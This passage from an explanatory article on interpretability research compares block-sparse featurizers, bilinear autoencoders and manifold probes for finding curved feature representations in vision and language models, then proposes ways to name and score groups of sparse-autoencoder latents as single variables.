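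In a synthetic test with known manifolds, single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of a factor's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. The clearest real case is InceptionV1, where one block stayed active across all the curve orientations that are otherwise split among separate curve-detecting neurons and SAE latents. That block also contained more than orientation. About 59% of its variance followed the full 360-degree turn, 18% repeated every 180 degrees and 12% every 120. The 180-degree pattern accounts for some neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. A label that named only one peak orientation would misdescribe those neurons.

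These results come from vision models, and the earlier results on synthetic features showed that blocks can still split a curved feature in two. In the plain-language account *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other domains to need different designs and doubt that block sparsity is right everywhere.

Bilinear autoencoders take a different route. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

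f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x)

Sums of such products can describe curved regions. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle, so two latents added together can detect the circle while responding equally to every point on it. An extra layer makes the autoencoder mix its latents, and the weights of that layer show which ones work together. Because the groups come from the weights alone, a corpus full of war reporting can distort them only through training.

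Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups in a small Qwen model and found nonlinear structure in roughly half. One group formed an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. They chose to show the most interesting cases, and they haven't yet tested whether steering along these shapes changes the model's behaviour.

The third alternative starts from the variable. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a probe that needs texts with known values z, such as release years. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself. This one looks for whatever functions of z the activations predict best, by minimising

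E[(f(z) − w · x − b)²]

over the function f and the weights together. Each f must have mean 0 and variance 1, so that it can't shrink to nothing, and must be uncorrelated with the ones before it. A second regression finds the direction that goes with each function, and together they trace the curve.

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The best-predicted function of time was almost exactly the year. After a rotation to make the functions as sparse as possible, five time functions roughly separated the decades, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works, and many of the 32 location functions each corresponded to one state. So the model represents some order within a century, at least for modern works, whereas the study of historical figures' death dates did not find such order.

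Before the rotation, someone would label the leading function "release year". After it, they would label the functions "the 1980s" or with the name of a state. The rotation changes only the axes, while the curve and the model stay the same. An SAE's sparsity penalty has a similar effect on the choice of axes during training, so a latent that looks like a decade is weak evidence that the model divides time into decades.

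Steering supports the curve as a whole. Modell added points from it to the activations for 1,400 works and found that the model's answers about release dates moved towards the target year, though how well this worked varied with the layer and the target. A researcher could also use such a curve to collect SAE latents whose directions lie close to it, then measure each one's peak. But somebody has to think of the variable and gather thousands of labelled examples first, so this approach would have missed the scientific-uncertainty scale.

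### Naming the variable and scoring the name

The researcher supplies the name when using a probe, but unsupervised methods produce groups without names. Engels and colleagues recognised their groups by looking at plots, as did Dooms and Gauderis. Bhalla and colleagues explain the fitting and clustering in detail, but they don't describe a step for naming a cluster or a score for the names they give.

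With a different prompt, an explainer could probably label a group of latents as one variable. The couplings may already give the order of the latents, since neighbours tend to be active together and distant ones exclude each other. The explainer would receive a few texts for each latent in that order, with an instruction to name what changes from the first set to the last. Given texts about blizzards, icy roads, spring gardens, beaches and heatwaves, a current model would very likely answer "temperature", though it might answer "season", which fits those examples nearly as well.

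A simple way to score a proposed name is to give a scorer the name and the five sets of texts in random order, and have the scorer arrange the sets along the variable. Guessing would succeed one time in 60, counting either direction as correct. With three latents it would succeed one time in three, so small groups can't be scored this way. "Weather" would score badly because it gives the scorer no direction to sort by. "Season" would score well, and only texts that separate season from temperature, such as a report of a 30-degree January day in Sydney, would show that it is wrong. Latent D should be strongly active on that report if the variable is temperature.

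Another test is to leave one latent, such as latent C, out of the entry. If the scorer is given the peaks of the other four, at −20, 0, 24 and 37 degrees, it should predict that the missing latent peaks around 12 and activates on texts about mild days. A correct prediction would strongly support the name, because no label written for latent C contributed to it. The test would not work for variables that the dictionary covers unevenly.

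Simulation scoring can also test the whole entry. The scorer reads the variable's name and each latent's peak and half-strength points, then predicts activations on new texts. Comparing the resulting score with the score for separate labels on the same texts would show whether grouping helps. For character counts and years stated in digits, a short program can get the value from the text and apply the curve, which avoids relying on a scorer that can't count. Temperature is harder because many passages describe a cold morning without giving a number.
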